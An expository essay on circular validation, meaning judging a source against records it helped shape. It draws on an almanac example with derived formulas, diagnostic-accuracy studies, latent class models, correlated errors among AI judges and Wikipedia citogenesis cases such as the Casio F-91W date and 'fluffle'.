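# Circular validation: when a trusted source shapes the records used to check it

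## How a source earns a reputation, and what makes a check circular

Circular validation means checking a source against a record that the source has influenced. The source may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The record is whatever people compare its claims with, such as an encyclopedia, an answer key, a case file, a log or a written account of an outcome. Each comparison of a claim with the record is a check, and a match normally counts in the source's favour. But if the source wrote the entry, or influenced how someone else wrote it, the claim might match even if it is false.

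### From matches to trust

A woman buys an almanac that lists tide times, town populations and the dates of old floods. She cannot judge its accuracy from the book alone, so she looks up a hundred of its claims at the town library. Ninety-two match. She concludes that the almanac is right about nine times in ten and starts to rely on it for things she cannot look up, such as the depth of a harbour two hundred miles away.

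She first infers that the almanac is right because it matches the library, and then extends that conclusion from the hundred claims she checked to the thousands she did not. David Hume gave the general form of this argument in the eighteenth century. O'Brien quotes his view in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2020) that people credit witnesses and historians because they "are accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality.

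A match is evidence that the almanac is right because a match would be much less likely if it were wrong. An almanac can misstate the population of a town of 12,400 in thousands of ways, and a clerk who counted the town separately would rarely arrive at the same wrong figure. But suppose the librarian filled gaps in her local gazetteer from the almanac, and thirty of the hundred entries the woman looked up were among those she had copied. Those thirty would match even if the almanac were wrong, so they are no evidence of its accuracy, yet they are included in the woman's ninety-two matches.

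She needs an independent record, meaning one whose errors, given the truth, do not depend on what the source said. The definition includes "given the truth" because two good reference books can be independent and still agree on nearly everything, since both are accurate. The test is whether, where the almanac is wrong, the library is more likely than usual to contain the same mistake.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
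|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a | Share of the source's claims that are true | Unknown; the woman is trying to find it out |
| Agreement rate | g | Share of checks in which source and record match | 92 of 100, or 0.92 |
| Reputation, or trust | T | Accuracy that people attribute to the source on the strength of past checks | About 0.9 |
| Contaminated share | λ | Share of the record's entries that repeat the source's own claims | 30 of the 100 entries she looked up, or 0.30 |

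The woman observes g, uses it to set T, and hopes T is close to a. If she knew λ, she could work out how much of g to discount, but she cannot learn λ from anything on the library's shelves.

George Campbell, a contemporary of Hume's, found a weakness in the argument that bears on her visit to the library. Hume had written that nobody in any age or country ever observed a resurrection, and Campbell asked how anyone could know that except by testimony. In 1992, Anthony Coady similarly argued that one person's first-hand observations are far too few to show that witnesses in general are reliable. O'Brien reports that many philosophers think this defeats the idea that each of us could justify trust in testimony from our own experience alone. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a vast number of our beliefs come from what others have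 told us. The woman's beliefs about the town do too, since she compared one book with another and never counted the inhabitants herself.

Her check still works if the library's figure didn't come through the almanac, for example if a census clerk collected it door to door. Campbell's objection is therefore a good reason to ask where a record came from, but not to give up on records altogether.

People often judge a report by what they already believe instead of consulting a record. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) contrasts trust based on known outcomes with trust based on how well a report fits the listener's current beliefs. Someone who hears that the Earth is flat may find the idea very slightly more likely than before, but will also trust the speaker less. This is sensible, and there is experimental evidence that people do it. But the listener's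 own memory then serves as the record, and if the speaker supplied the beliefs in it, checking a new report against them is circular.

### Three ways to agree without being right

In the library example, the librarian copied from the almanac into the gazetteer, so the source shaped the record used to check it. Only this kind of dependence makes validation circular in the strict sense. It means we can't conclude that the almanac is right because it matches the gazetteer, and looking up more entries doesn't help as long as the librarian keeps copying.

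The copying can also run the other way. Suppose the almanac's compiler took his figures from the library's gazetteer. This is leakage, like a student seeing the answer key before an exam. The copied figures are as accurate as the library's entries, so if the library is good, the almanac is right about them. But checking them gives the woman no reason to trust the almanac about the harbour two hundred miles away, for which the compiler had no gazetteer to copy. She could expose the copying by testing the almanac on questions that the library could not yet answer when the almanac went to press.

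The two books may instead have taken their figures from the same old government survey, in which case both repeat its errors. This shared dependence is easy to overlook because the source and the record used to check it have had no contact. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, found it in most of the 44 studies they examined of AI systems that look for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of the studies, the "correct" answer was a human reading of the same image that the system had received, and in one more they could not establish where the answer came from. If the image does not show a lesion, neither the dentist nor the system can see it. In one series of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view detected only 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination.

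One commercial product family had a sensitivity (the share of diseased teeth it caught) of 92.3% when checked against people who read the same X-rays, and 47.9% when checked against specialists who read three-dimensional scans without seeing the system's results. The two evaluations also differed in size, patients and design, so the gap can't all be attributed to the reference, and Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the pair only as an illustration. They argue more generally that the remedy depends on how the reference is tied to the system. Hiding the system's output from the dentist stops it from shaping the record, but if both read the same image, the check also needs information that the system never used. They also distinguish independence from accuracy, since a three-dimensional scan can be independent of the X-ray and still miss about a tenth of the disease.

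The shared third party can also be a public account rather than an image. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares workers' own reports of using AI with an index built from a panel of language models' ratings of how exposed different jobs are to AI. The models may have learned a public account of which jobs are exposed, and workers may rely on the same account when they decide whether their software counts as AI. Averaging over more models cannot remove an error that all of them share. The index still predicted reported use after the researchers added nine existing measures of exposure, although its marginal effect fell from 0.226 to 0.154. That is some evidence that the index contains information the existing measures lack, but it does not settle whether the models and the workers drew on the same account. The researchers treat the association as descriptive only.

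Shared training can do the same to an AI system and the model that grades it. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "validation collapse" for research systems that generate ideas, run experiments and then approve their own results through self-review, closely related models or benchmark scores. By their own coding, 15 of 21 systems clearly fit this pattern. The other six had added some outside or adversarial checks, but none had to pass an independent check to proceed.

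### Four routes by which a source shapes the record

The simplest way for a source to shape the records used to check it is to write them itself. A night watchman tells his employer that he walked the grounds every hour, and the employer confirms it in the logbook, which the watchman keeps. Medical researchers call the clinical version incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* explains it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The prediction is checked against whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray before they decided. The same review found that three studies of police methods for detecting drug influence had used a field sobriety test both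 to test for impairment and to prove it.

A source can also affect which of its errors are recorded, even when every entry in the record is correct. A mushroom expert sorts a hundred mushrooms for a group of pickers and calls sixty edible and forty poisonous. The pickers eat the sixty, and one makes somebody ill. They throw away the forty, of which twenty-five were harmless. The record covers only the mushrooms they ate, so it shows that he was right about 59 of 60, although he was right about only 74 of the full hundred.

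In medicine, this is called partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the usual form, in which patients with a positive result are more likely to get the definitive examination. Diseased patients whom the test missed then drop out of the count, so the test's sensitivity looks too high. Healthy patients whom it correctly cleared also drop out, so its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) looks too low. Selective recording can therefore make a source look better on one measure and worse on another.

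Sometimes the source changes the outcome itself. Suppose a restaurant critic predicts that a new bistro will close within a year, her readers stay away, and it closes. This case fits the definitions above awkwardly, because the prediction was correct, the record is accurate, and λ may be zero. Yet the match no longer supports the belief that she can tell a failing business from a sound one. A source's influence can also make its forecasts look worse. If an engineer warns that a bridge will flood and the council raises the bridge, a naive count of his forecasts will include one failure.

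Finally, the source can influence whoever does the checking. Suppose a senior surveyor tells a trainee that a wall is forty metres long and sends her to measure it. She gets 39.2, assumes that the tape slipped, and measures again until she gets something closer to forty. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a similar problem in hospitals called diagnostic review bias, in which a reader who knows that the first test was positive may search the reference scan harder for signs of disease.

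*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this route directly with 410 people, who sorted quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston into themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label was kept if at least three chose it. Some people worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model (GPT-4 or Llama 3.1). Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they adopted the model's labels so readily that the distribution of labels shifted. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, since a quotation can have several defensible labels, but the higher score can't show whether they were.

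None of these routes requires anyone to cheat. The watchman may have walked every round. The annotators in the experiment were also paying attention. Schroeder and colleagues included questions that tested basic understanding, and people who saw suggestions did not fail them at a statistically significantly higher rate than people who didn't. Pavlou and colleagues even defend one study that had incorporation bias. It tested how well scans detect faults in the shunts that drain fluid from the brain, and it recorded a fault when surgeons decided to operate, a decision they made after seeing the scans. No independent standard existed, and ignoring the scans would have been poor medical practice.

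### Errors that resemble circular validation

Circular reporting makes one origin look like several. When five newspapers take a story from the same agency dispatch, a reader may count five witnesses. Circular reporting is a mistake about how much support a single claim has, whereas circular validation concerns a source's track record. Both can occur in one case, such as when an encyclopedia cites an article that had copied the encyclopedia. Both also occurred in Alex Haley's research for *Roots*, his 1976 novel about his family's descent from an enslaved Gambian. A man in the Gambian town of Juffure told Haley a story strikingly like his family's oral history, which it seemed to confirm. Later inquiries found that the man was retelling what Haley had told Gambian experts.

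In circular reasoning, a premise already assumes the conclusion, and a careful reader can find the fault in the argument itself. The woman's argument in the library is not circular in this sense. Her premises are true, since she did look up a hundred claims and ninety-two did match, and she assumes nothing about the almanac. The defect is in the gazetteer's history, so rereading her argument would not reveal it.

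The closest relative is probably using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it, which statisticians call circular analysis or double dipping. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on how fast neurons fire. They then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and the quiet ones appear to speed up. But neurons that were quiet partly by chance will tend to fire faster the next time even without the treatment. A related fault is to present what a field already knows as a new discovery. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that this fault has affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade, and he calls the circularity inadvertent.

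Double dipping is closer to leakage than to circular validation, because the claim is drawn from the data but doesn't change them. A fresh sample is enough to expose double dipping, but new gazetteer entries would not help the woman in the library, because the librarian may have copied those from the almanac too.

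## What agreement with a contaminated record measures

The woman in the library found 92 matches in 100 checks, but 30 of them were on entries that the librarian had copied from the almanac. Without those 30, 62 of 70 checks match, and her estimate of the almanac's accuracy drops only from 92% to about 89%. If the librarian had copied 80 entries and she had still found 92 matches, only 12 of the remaining 20 checks would match, or 60%. The woman can't tell which of these situations she is in.

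### One score, many accuracies

The formulas below and the numbers calculated from them are original and follow from the definitions of a, g and λ. Published results are credited to their authors by name.

Suppose for now that every entry the librarian did not copy is true, and that she copied the almanac's true and false claims at the same rate. A copied entry always matches. Any other entry matches only if the almanac is right, which has probability a. So the agreement rate is

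g = λ + (1 − λ)a = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − a)

The second form is easier to read in terms of mismatches. A check exposes an error only if the almanac is wrong and the entry came from somewhere else, so the share of mismatches is (1 − λ)(1 − a). Very different sources can end up with the same share:

| Accuracy (a) | Contaminated share (λ) | False claims per 1,000 | False claims that checks expose | Agreement rate (g) |
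|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 200 | 40 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 0.96 |

An almanac that is wrong 40% of the time can therefore score as well as one that is wrong 4% of the time, so g does not identify a.

The woman can still say something if she can put a ceiling on λ. Suppose the library's accession book shows that half of the gazetteer's entries are older than the almanac. The librarian can't have copied those, so λ is at most 0.5. For a given g, a higher λ implies a lower a, which gives a floor:

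a ≥ 1 − (1 − g)/(1 − λmax)

With g = 0.96 and λmax = 0.5, the almanac's accuracy is between 92% and 96%. The upper bound equals g because copying can only have raised the score. The lower bound falls to 80% when λmax is 0.8 and to 60% when it is 0.9. When λmax reaches g, the lower bound is zero, so the score no longer guarantees any accuracy.

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, prove a related bound for software that sorts malware into families. They group files that almost certainly belong to the same family, whichever family that is, so they don't have to rely on doubtful family labels. A classifier that splits such a group must be wrong about some of the files in it, which gives an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy. The bound holds only if the grouping contains no more mistakes than the researchers assumed, and they concede that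 choosing this number will probably take some guesswork. The woman has the same difficulty with λmax, which she must get from something like the accession book because she can't work it out from the matches.

### How the worse source can rank first

When a contaminated record is used to judge which of two sources is better, the contamination favours the source that the librarian copied.

Put a second almanac on the shelf, with a higher accuracy b, and let c be the share of claims on which the two almanacs agree. On an entry copied from the first almanac, the rival matches only when it agrees with the first almanac. On the other entries, it matches when it is right. The rival's agreement rate is therefore λc + (1 − λ)b, against λ + (1 − λ)a for the first almanac. The worse almanac ranks first once

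λ > (b − a)/((b − a) + (1 − c))

Suppose two almanacs make yes-or-no claims with independent errors, and one is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8) and the other 90% (b = 0.9). They agree when both are right (0.72) or both are wrong (0.02), so c = 0.74. The crossover is 0.10/0.36, so the less accurate almanac scores higher once the librarian has copied more than about 28% of her entries from it. If she has copied half, the 80% almanac scores 90% and the 90% almanac scores 82%.

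The crossover is at most one half. If the rival is more accurate by b − a, it must be right and the first almanac wrong on at least that share of claims, so 1 − c is at least b − a. Once the librarian has copied more than half of the record from the first almanac, even a rival that is never wrong ranks below it. If a high ranking persuades more librarians to copy the first almanac, λ rises further.

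The rival's publisher can improve its score by copying too. Suppose λ is 0.5 and it replaces half of its answers, chosen at random, with those of the first almanac. The rival's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but its score rises from 82% to 86%. Random imitation pays only above the crossover. Selective imitation pays well below it. Where the two almanacs disagree on a yes-or-no claim, let p be the probability that the rival's answer is right. Keeping that answer produces a match with probability (1 − λ)p, and switching produces one with probability λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p). The publisher gains by switching whenever

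p < 1/(2(1 − λ))

With a clean record, the threshold is 50%, so the publisher defers to the other almanac only when that almanac is more likely to be right. At λ = 0.2, the threshold is 62.5%, so the publisher gains by printing some answers it believes are probably false.

A record can favor a source that shares its errors, even if neither copied the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark wrong answers correct when they would have given the same ones. When nobody has measured a judge's error rates on the kind of agent being tested, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a set of possible values, and a range of possible ranks instead of a single order. That also seems right for contaminated records. If the woman in the example above knows only that λ is between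 10% and 40%, either almanac could deserve first place.

### How many more checks contamination requires

If the woman somehow knew λ exactly, she could work back from g to a, but each check would give her less information. A difference of four percentage points in accuracy changes agreement by only 4(1 − λ) points, which is 0.4 points when λ is 0.9.

The random variation in g also shrinks as g approaches 1, which makes up for part of this. The number of checks she needs, relative to a clean record, is

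(1 − (1 − λ)(1 − a)) / (a(1 − λ))

When accuracy is near 80%, she needs 400 checks against a clean record to bring the standard error of her estimate down to two percentage points, which is roughly enough to tell 80% from 84%. She needs 900 checks when λ is 0.5, 2,400 when it is 0.8, and 4,900 when it is 0.9, which is about 12 times as many as with a clean record. If she could recognise and skip the copied entries when λ is 0.9, she would still have to look up 4,000 entries to find 400 useful ones. She needs the other 900 checks because she can't tell which entries are copied.

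If she doesn't know λ, no number of checks is enough to determine a. More checks would let her estimate g as precisely as she liked, but every pair of a and λ that produces that g would still be possible.

### When the rest of the record is wrong too

The gazetteer's uncopied entries will also contain some mistakes. If these are independent of the almanac's mistakes, they lower the almanac's measured accuracy, because the gazetteer will be wrong on some claims that the almanac got right. If the uncopied entries are 95% accurate and the claims are again yes-or-no, an almanac that is 80% accurate will match only 77% of them. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a medical example, in which a computer's diagnoses look less accurate than they are when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct.

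Ordinary errors therefore lower the score while copying raises it, and the two effects can cancel. In this example they cancel when λ is about 13%, and the score then equals the almanac's accuracy of 80%. The floor from the accession book still holds as long as the gazetteer's own errors are independent and the almanac is right more than half the time. But the woman can no longer assume that the almanac's accuracy is at most g. If the gazetteer and the almanac took some errors from the same old survey, those errors would match as copied entries do, so she would have to count them under λ.

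The other assumption was that the librarian copies true and false claims at the same rate. That may be too generous. She turns to the almanac when she has no figure of her own, which is likeliest for remote villages and forgotten floods, where the almanac's compiler probably had little to go on either. The formula needs only one change. When the almanac is right, it matches whether or not the librarian copied the entry. Copying makes a difference only when the almanac is wrong, so if λF is the contaminated share among its false claims,

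g = a + (1 − a)λF

Suppose an almanac is 80% accurate and a librarian has filled in 10% of the gazetteer by copying from it. If she copied entries at random, the almanac scores 82% against the gazetteer. If all the copied entries are false, they cover half of the almanac's errors and it scores 90%. If she had copied 20% of the gazetteer in this way, it would score 100%. The share of copied entries at which the almanac overtakes its 90% accurate rival also falls, from 28% of the record to under 6%.

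This also lowers the floor. If the woman knows only that λ is at most λmax, and not which entries were copied, she can conclude only that a is at least g − λmax. With a score of 96% and a ceiling of 50%, the floor is 46% instead of 92%. A librarian who verifies figures before copying them would make errors rarer among the copied entries and shift the result in the opposite direction. The result therefore depends on why the librarian copied, as well as how much. A record that leaves out a source's errors, as the mushroom pickers' did, can make the source look more accurate than it is even if the record has no false entries.

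### Incorporation bias

The medical counterpart of the librarian's copying is incorporation bias, which Pavlou and colleagues say inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

A contaminated record can also affect comparisons between tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker, as a test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of the 18, the older test that researchers compared it with, such as C-reactive protein, was also part of the reference standard. This could favor the older test and lead a study to rank the two in the wrong order. The review does not estimate how often this happened.

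The size of the bias is usually unknown, for the same reason that the woman can't learn λ from the shelves. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* covers studies in which practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine classified stroke patients into syndromes by the appearance of their tongues. The syndrome definitions included the tongue signs or did not clearly exclude them. According to the review, the reported accuracy may therefore be inflated to an unknown degree, and no statistical adjustment in a meta-analysis can restore the missing independence. Pooling more such studies would narrow the error bars around g.

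When a test and its reference merely tend to fail on the same patients, the effect can be just as large. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example of a reference test that catches half of typhoid cases and has no false positives. The new test catches 80%. Of every 100 people with typhoid, the reference finds 50. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 40 of those 50, so the study correctly measures its sensitivity as 80%. If the tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid, the new test finds 48 of the 50 and appears to have a sensitivity of 96%. It still misses 20 of the 100 patients, but the reference also missed 18 of them, so the study doesn't count those 18 as cases.

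Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed dental AI and found that most systems are checked against human readings of the same X-ray. They work out what a score from such a check would mean if a system simply reproduced the reader's labels. In their example, the system has a reported sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, but the reader sees only 27% of the disease that tissue examination would confirm, so the system's sensitivity to the disease itself would be about 26%. They call this a scenario and not a correction, because a real system might find lesions that the reader missed. They also cite work showing that errors in a reference can bias apparent sensitivity in either direction, depending partly on how far the test and the reference share errors. A study that uses only the reader's labels can't measure how far they do.

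### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

If no record is fully reliable, we may still learn something from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It uses the guess to estimate how often each observer errs, revises the guess by giving the more reliable observers more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

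Hui and Walter found a formula that solves the case where everyone in two populations with different rates of disease takes the same two tests. Each person falls into one of four groups (positive on both tests, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second), which gives three independent proportions per population and six in all. There are six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the prevalence in each population. The data can therefore determine all six, provided that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests err independently.

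Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated false negative rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. The study that supplied the Missouri data had also reported on 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, among whom the rates were 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine. The agreement is encouraging because Hui and Walter's method didn't use the cultures. But both sets of figures may include some of the same patients, and the false positive rates couldn't be checked on patients who all had tuberculosis. The agreement is also a little surprising, because the method assumes that the two tests make independent errors. Hui and Walter justify that assumption with the example of an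 X-ray and a blood test, which have unrelated bases, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests applied to the arm.

The equations always have a second solution, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped and each test is wrong wherever it was right in the first. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. So even in the best case, the data alone can't establish that any test is right.

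If the woman has the second almanac, the same approach can help her detect the copying that she could not see from the first comparison alone. She can measure how often each almanac agrees with the gazetteer and how often the almanacs agree with each other. In the example with λ = 0.5, these rates are 90%, 82% and 74%. The only values that fit them are a = 0.8, b = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, provided that the almanacs err independently, the uncopied entries are true and the copying was random.

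But suppose the rival's publisher took 5% of its answers from the first almanac. The three rates barely change, to 90%, 82.4% and 75.3%. If the woman still assumes that the almanacs err independently, she will calculate that about 30% of the gazetteer is contaminated and that both almanacs are about 86% accurate, so this small amount of copying removes the whole difference between their estimated accuracies. If instead the librarian had copied every entry, and the woman used Dawid and Skene's method with the two almanacs and the gazetteer as three independent observers, the best fit would estimate that the first almanac and the gazetteer were perfect and the rival was 74% accurate.

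Statisticians have found the same weakness by testing latent class models, which treat the true answer as unobserved, on simulated data where the true answer is known. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated five tests for the tropical infection melioidosis, four of which could share errors because they all look for antibodies. When the tests shared errors, a model that assumed independence gave biased estimates, and its 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. Treating the fifth test, a bacterial culture, as perfect also caused substantial bias. In other simulations, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* found that the independence model missed the link between two highly dependent tests and gave accuracy estimates that were off by up to 20%.

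Researchers disagree about whether shared errors can be detected from the results alone. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of laboratory methods for reading a gene variant, argues that with more than three tests, researchers can add correlation terms to the model and see whether it fits better. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its own data, and cites work in which the independence assumption was reasonable or did little harm. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, are less hopeful. They cite earlier simulations in which the usual measures of misfit did not reliably reveal which tests were dependent. Their own models showed promise when they specified the dependent pairs in advance, but ran into trouble when a complicated pattern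 had to be inferred from the data. *Latent Class Analysis*, on the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten tests or fewer, different forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart statistically, yet lead to substantially different estimates of accuracy.

The simulations give good reason to distrust an analysis that assumes independence without justification. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. That is sensible, but researchers still have to decide which form of dependence to allow for.

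The same methods are now common for AI judges, whose errors also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Asking a single model the same question several times is worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fitted a model of Dawid and Skene's type to repeated judgements as if each came from a separate observer. In all 42 settings, the fitted model's 95% intervals for how often the AI wrongly accepted an item missed the value computed from human labels, and the fitted model underestimated the total error rate. The paper proposes an extra parameter for the correlation between repeats, but notes that the parameters are no longer identified when the correlation is one, that is, when the judge always repeats its first answer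 and asking again adds no information.

### Why unlimited evidence may not settle the matter

Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian reasoner who gives the truth some initial probability will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. If so, two such reasoners who see the same evidence should come to agree, even if they start far apart.

Suppose two readers consider only the first two rows of the table above. Either the almanac is 96% accurate and the gazetteer is clean, or the almanac is 80% accurate and the librarian copied 80% of the entries. One reader thinks the first possibility is 70% likely, and the other thinks 30%. Both possibilities predict 96 matches in every hundred checks, so no match or mismatch favours either. After a million checks, the readers' estimates are still 70% and 30%.

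These readers had serious doubts about where the record came from. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that a vanishingly small doubt can be enough to prevent agreement. In their example, two people watch an endless series of signals, each marked *a* or *b*, to find out whether the world is in state A or state B. Say one expects 70% of the signals to be *a* in state A and 30% in state B, while the other expects 71% and 29%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals carry no information and could show any frequency.

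If the share of *a* signals settles at 70%, the first person becomes almost certain of state A. For the second, 70% is outside the narrow range that either state would produce, so he concludes that the signals were uninformative, which he had thought very unlikely, and returns to his initial belief. If they began by giving state A probabilities of one third and two thirds, their final beliefs differ by at least a third whatever the share of *a* signals. Each is nearly sure in advance that he will learn the truth and that the other won't.

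Without the tiny doubt, both people would attribute the odd frequency to chance, however long the series, and conclude that the state was A. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that people who have no doubt about how the signals arise do come to agree whenever the signals can identify the answer.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in a broad class of models, whether disagreement lasts depends on how much probability people give to frequencies far from the ones they expect. Disagreement can last when that probability falls off slowly, but not when it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. They also show that when the doubt is small, beliefs come close together for a long time before they separate. A long period of agreement about a source is therefore weak evidence that people would still agree after many more checks.

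They use the example of a university promotion to explain why more of the same evidence can eventually count for less. A department chair tells the president that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal help the candidate, and five help more. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would begin to doubt the chair's claim about the journal.

The woman in the library can reason the same way about a score that is too good. Suppose she is sure that no almanac of this kind is more than 98% accurate, but this one matches the gazetteer on 99.9% of a very large number of checks. The agreement formula then implies that at least 95% of the gazetteer's entries repeat the almanac.

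## Encyclopedias that repeat their own sources

People use encyclopedias such as Wikipedia as records for checking other sources, but they also check Wikipedia itself, usually by following a footnote to a newspaper or a book. That check is circular if the newspaper's reporter took the fact from Wikipedia.

### How a false claim gets a footnote

The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this loop citogenesis in his web comic *xkcd* in November 2011. Someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia. A writer in a hurry reads the article and repeats the claim in print, often without mentioning Wikipedia. Later, a Wikipedia editor notices that the claim has no source, finds the printed piece, and cites it in a footnote. Other writers can then cite a respectable publication for the claim, and Wikipedia can cite their work in turn.

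The Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, came out in 1989. In 2009 somebody gave its release year on Wikipedia as 1991, and in 2011 the BBC repeated that year. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989 to people who asked, but the wrong year was hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as reliable. In 2019 KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, reported on the watch as an example of citogenesis. Editors then restored 1989, citing KSNV, about ten years after the error first appeared.

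The evidence for 1989 had been available for much of that time, but Wikipedia editors gave it little weight until a news organization published it. They have good reason to prefer published sources, since other editors can't verify what somebody says a manufacturer told them. In this case, though, the preference protected a claim that had reached the BBC from Wikipedia.

The second case began in 2007, when an editor added a sentence to the article on rabbits saying that people in parts of northern Canada often call a group of them a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010 and came back in 2015 with a footnote to a source dated 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word back to the 2007 edit.

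The source was published four years after the first version of the sentence but four years before the 2015 edit, so anyone who looked only at that edit would have seen nothing wrong with the dates. Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so an editor can look up when a claim first appeared and set aside any source published later. This check would have raised a warning in both cases, though it will sometimes exclude a good source, such as an article by a reporter who did telephone the manufacturer, and an older source can be wrong too.

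Repetition can make a claim about a word true, because a word means whatever people use it to mean, but it could never do this for the claim about the watch. Books published since the 2010s use "fluffle" for a group of rabbits. Something similar happened after a student wrote in 2008 that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers were using the name by 2010, and it appeared in books from university presses before *The New Yorker* told the story in 2014. An encyclopedia can now be right about a usage it started, like the critic whose review closes the bistro. The later usage is not evidence that the original editors knew anything, and the claim about what Canadians were already saying in 2007 still has no support.

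Citogenesis probably does more damage than you would expect from the number of affected footnotes. When an editor looks for a source for an unsourced claim, there is often an older one to find if the claim is true. A claim supported only by sources newer than itself is therefore more likely than usual to be false. This means the contaminated footnotes will tend to be attached to Wikipedia's errors, and as the last section showed, a small amount of copying raises the agreement rate most when it is concentrated there.

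### Experiments with new Wikipedia articles

To measure how much Wikipedia influences what other people publish, Neil Thompson and his co-authors prepared new articles, published a random half of them and held back the rest. Famous cases can't be used to measure this influence because we only hear about the errors that somebody caught. Comparing Wikipedia with later publications isn't enough either. Editors write about topics that researchers and judges already care about, so their articles would resemble those publications even if no researcher or judge ever read Wikipedia.

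In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, published some and withheld the rest. They then compared the wording of later scientific papers with both sets, and found that the papers moved towards the wording of the published articles. Thompson and Hanley had also found, across thousands of existing Wikipedia articles, a correlation between what an article said and what later papers said. They concluded from the experiment that about a third of this correlation was causal.

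Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues used the same design for law in *Trial by Internet* (2022). They wrote more than 150 articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions and again published a random half on Wikipedia. Publishing an article increased later citations of the decision by more than 20%. The increase came mainly from the High Court and was mostly absent from the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The researchers suspect that judges and clerks with heavier workloads rely on Wikipedia more. Wording from the articles also appeared in the judgments.

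The results of these experiments mean that the literature isn't independent of the encyclopedia. Suppose an editor counts how often other judges have cited a decision to determine whether it deserves its article. If the article raised the count from 50 to 60, ten of those citations are there because of the article, and the editor can't tell which ten. The experiments don't measure how often mistakes spread, because nobody planted errors in them, and a judge who finds a relevant precedent through Wikipedia and then reads it may well write a better judgment.

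### AI text in Wikipedia

A chatbot can create this loop without a reporter. One person pastes a chatbot's answer into Wikipedia. Another person gets the same answer from the chatbot, doubts it, and checks it against Wikipedia.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early attempt to measure how often people add AI-generated articles to Wikipedia. They used two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones.

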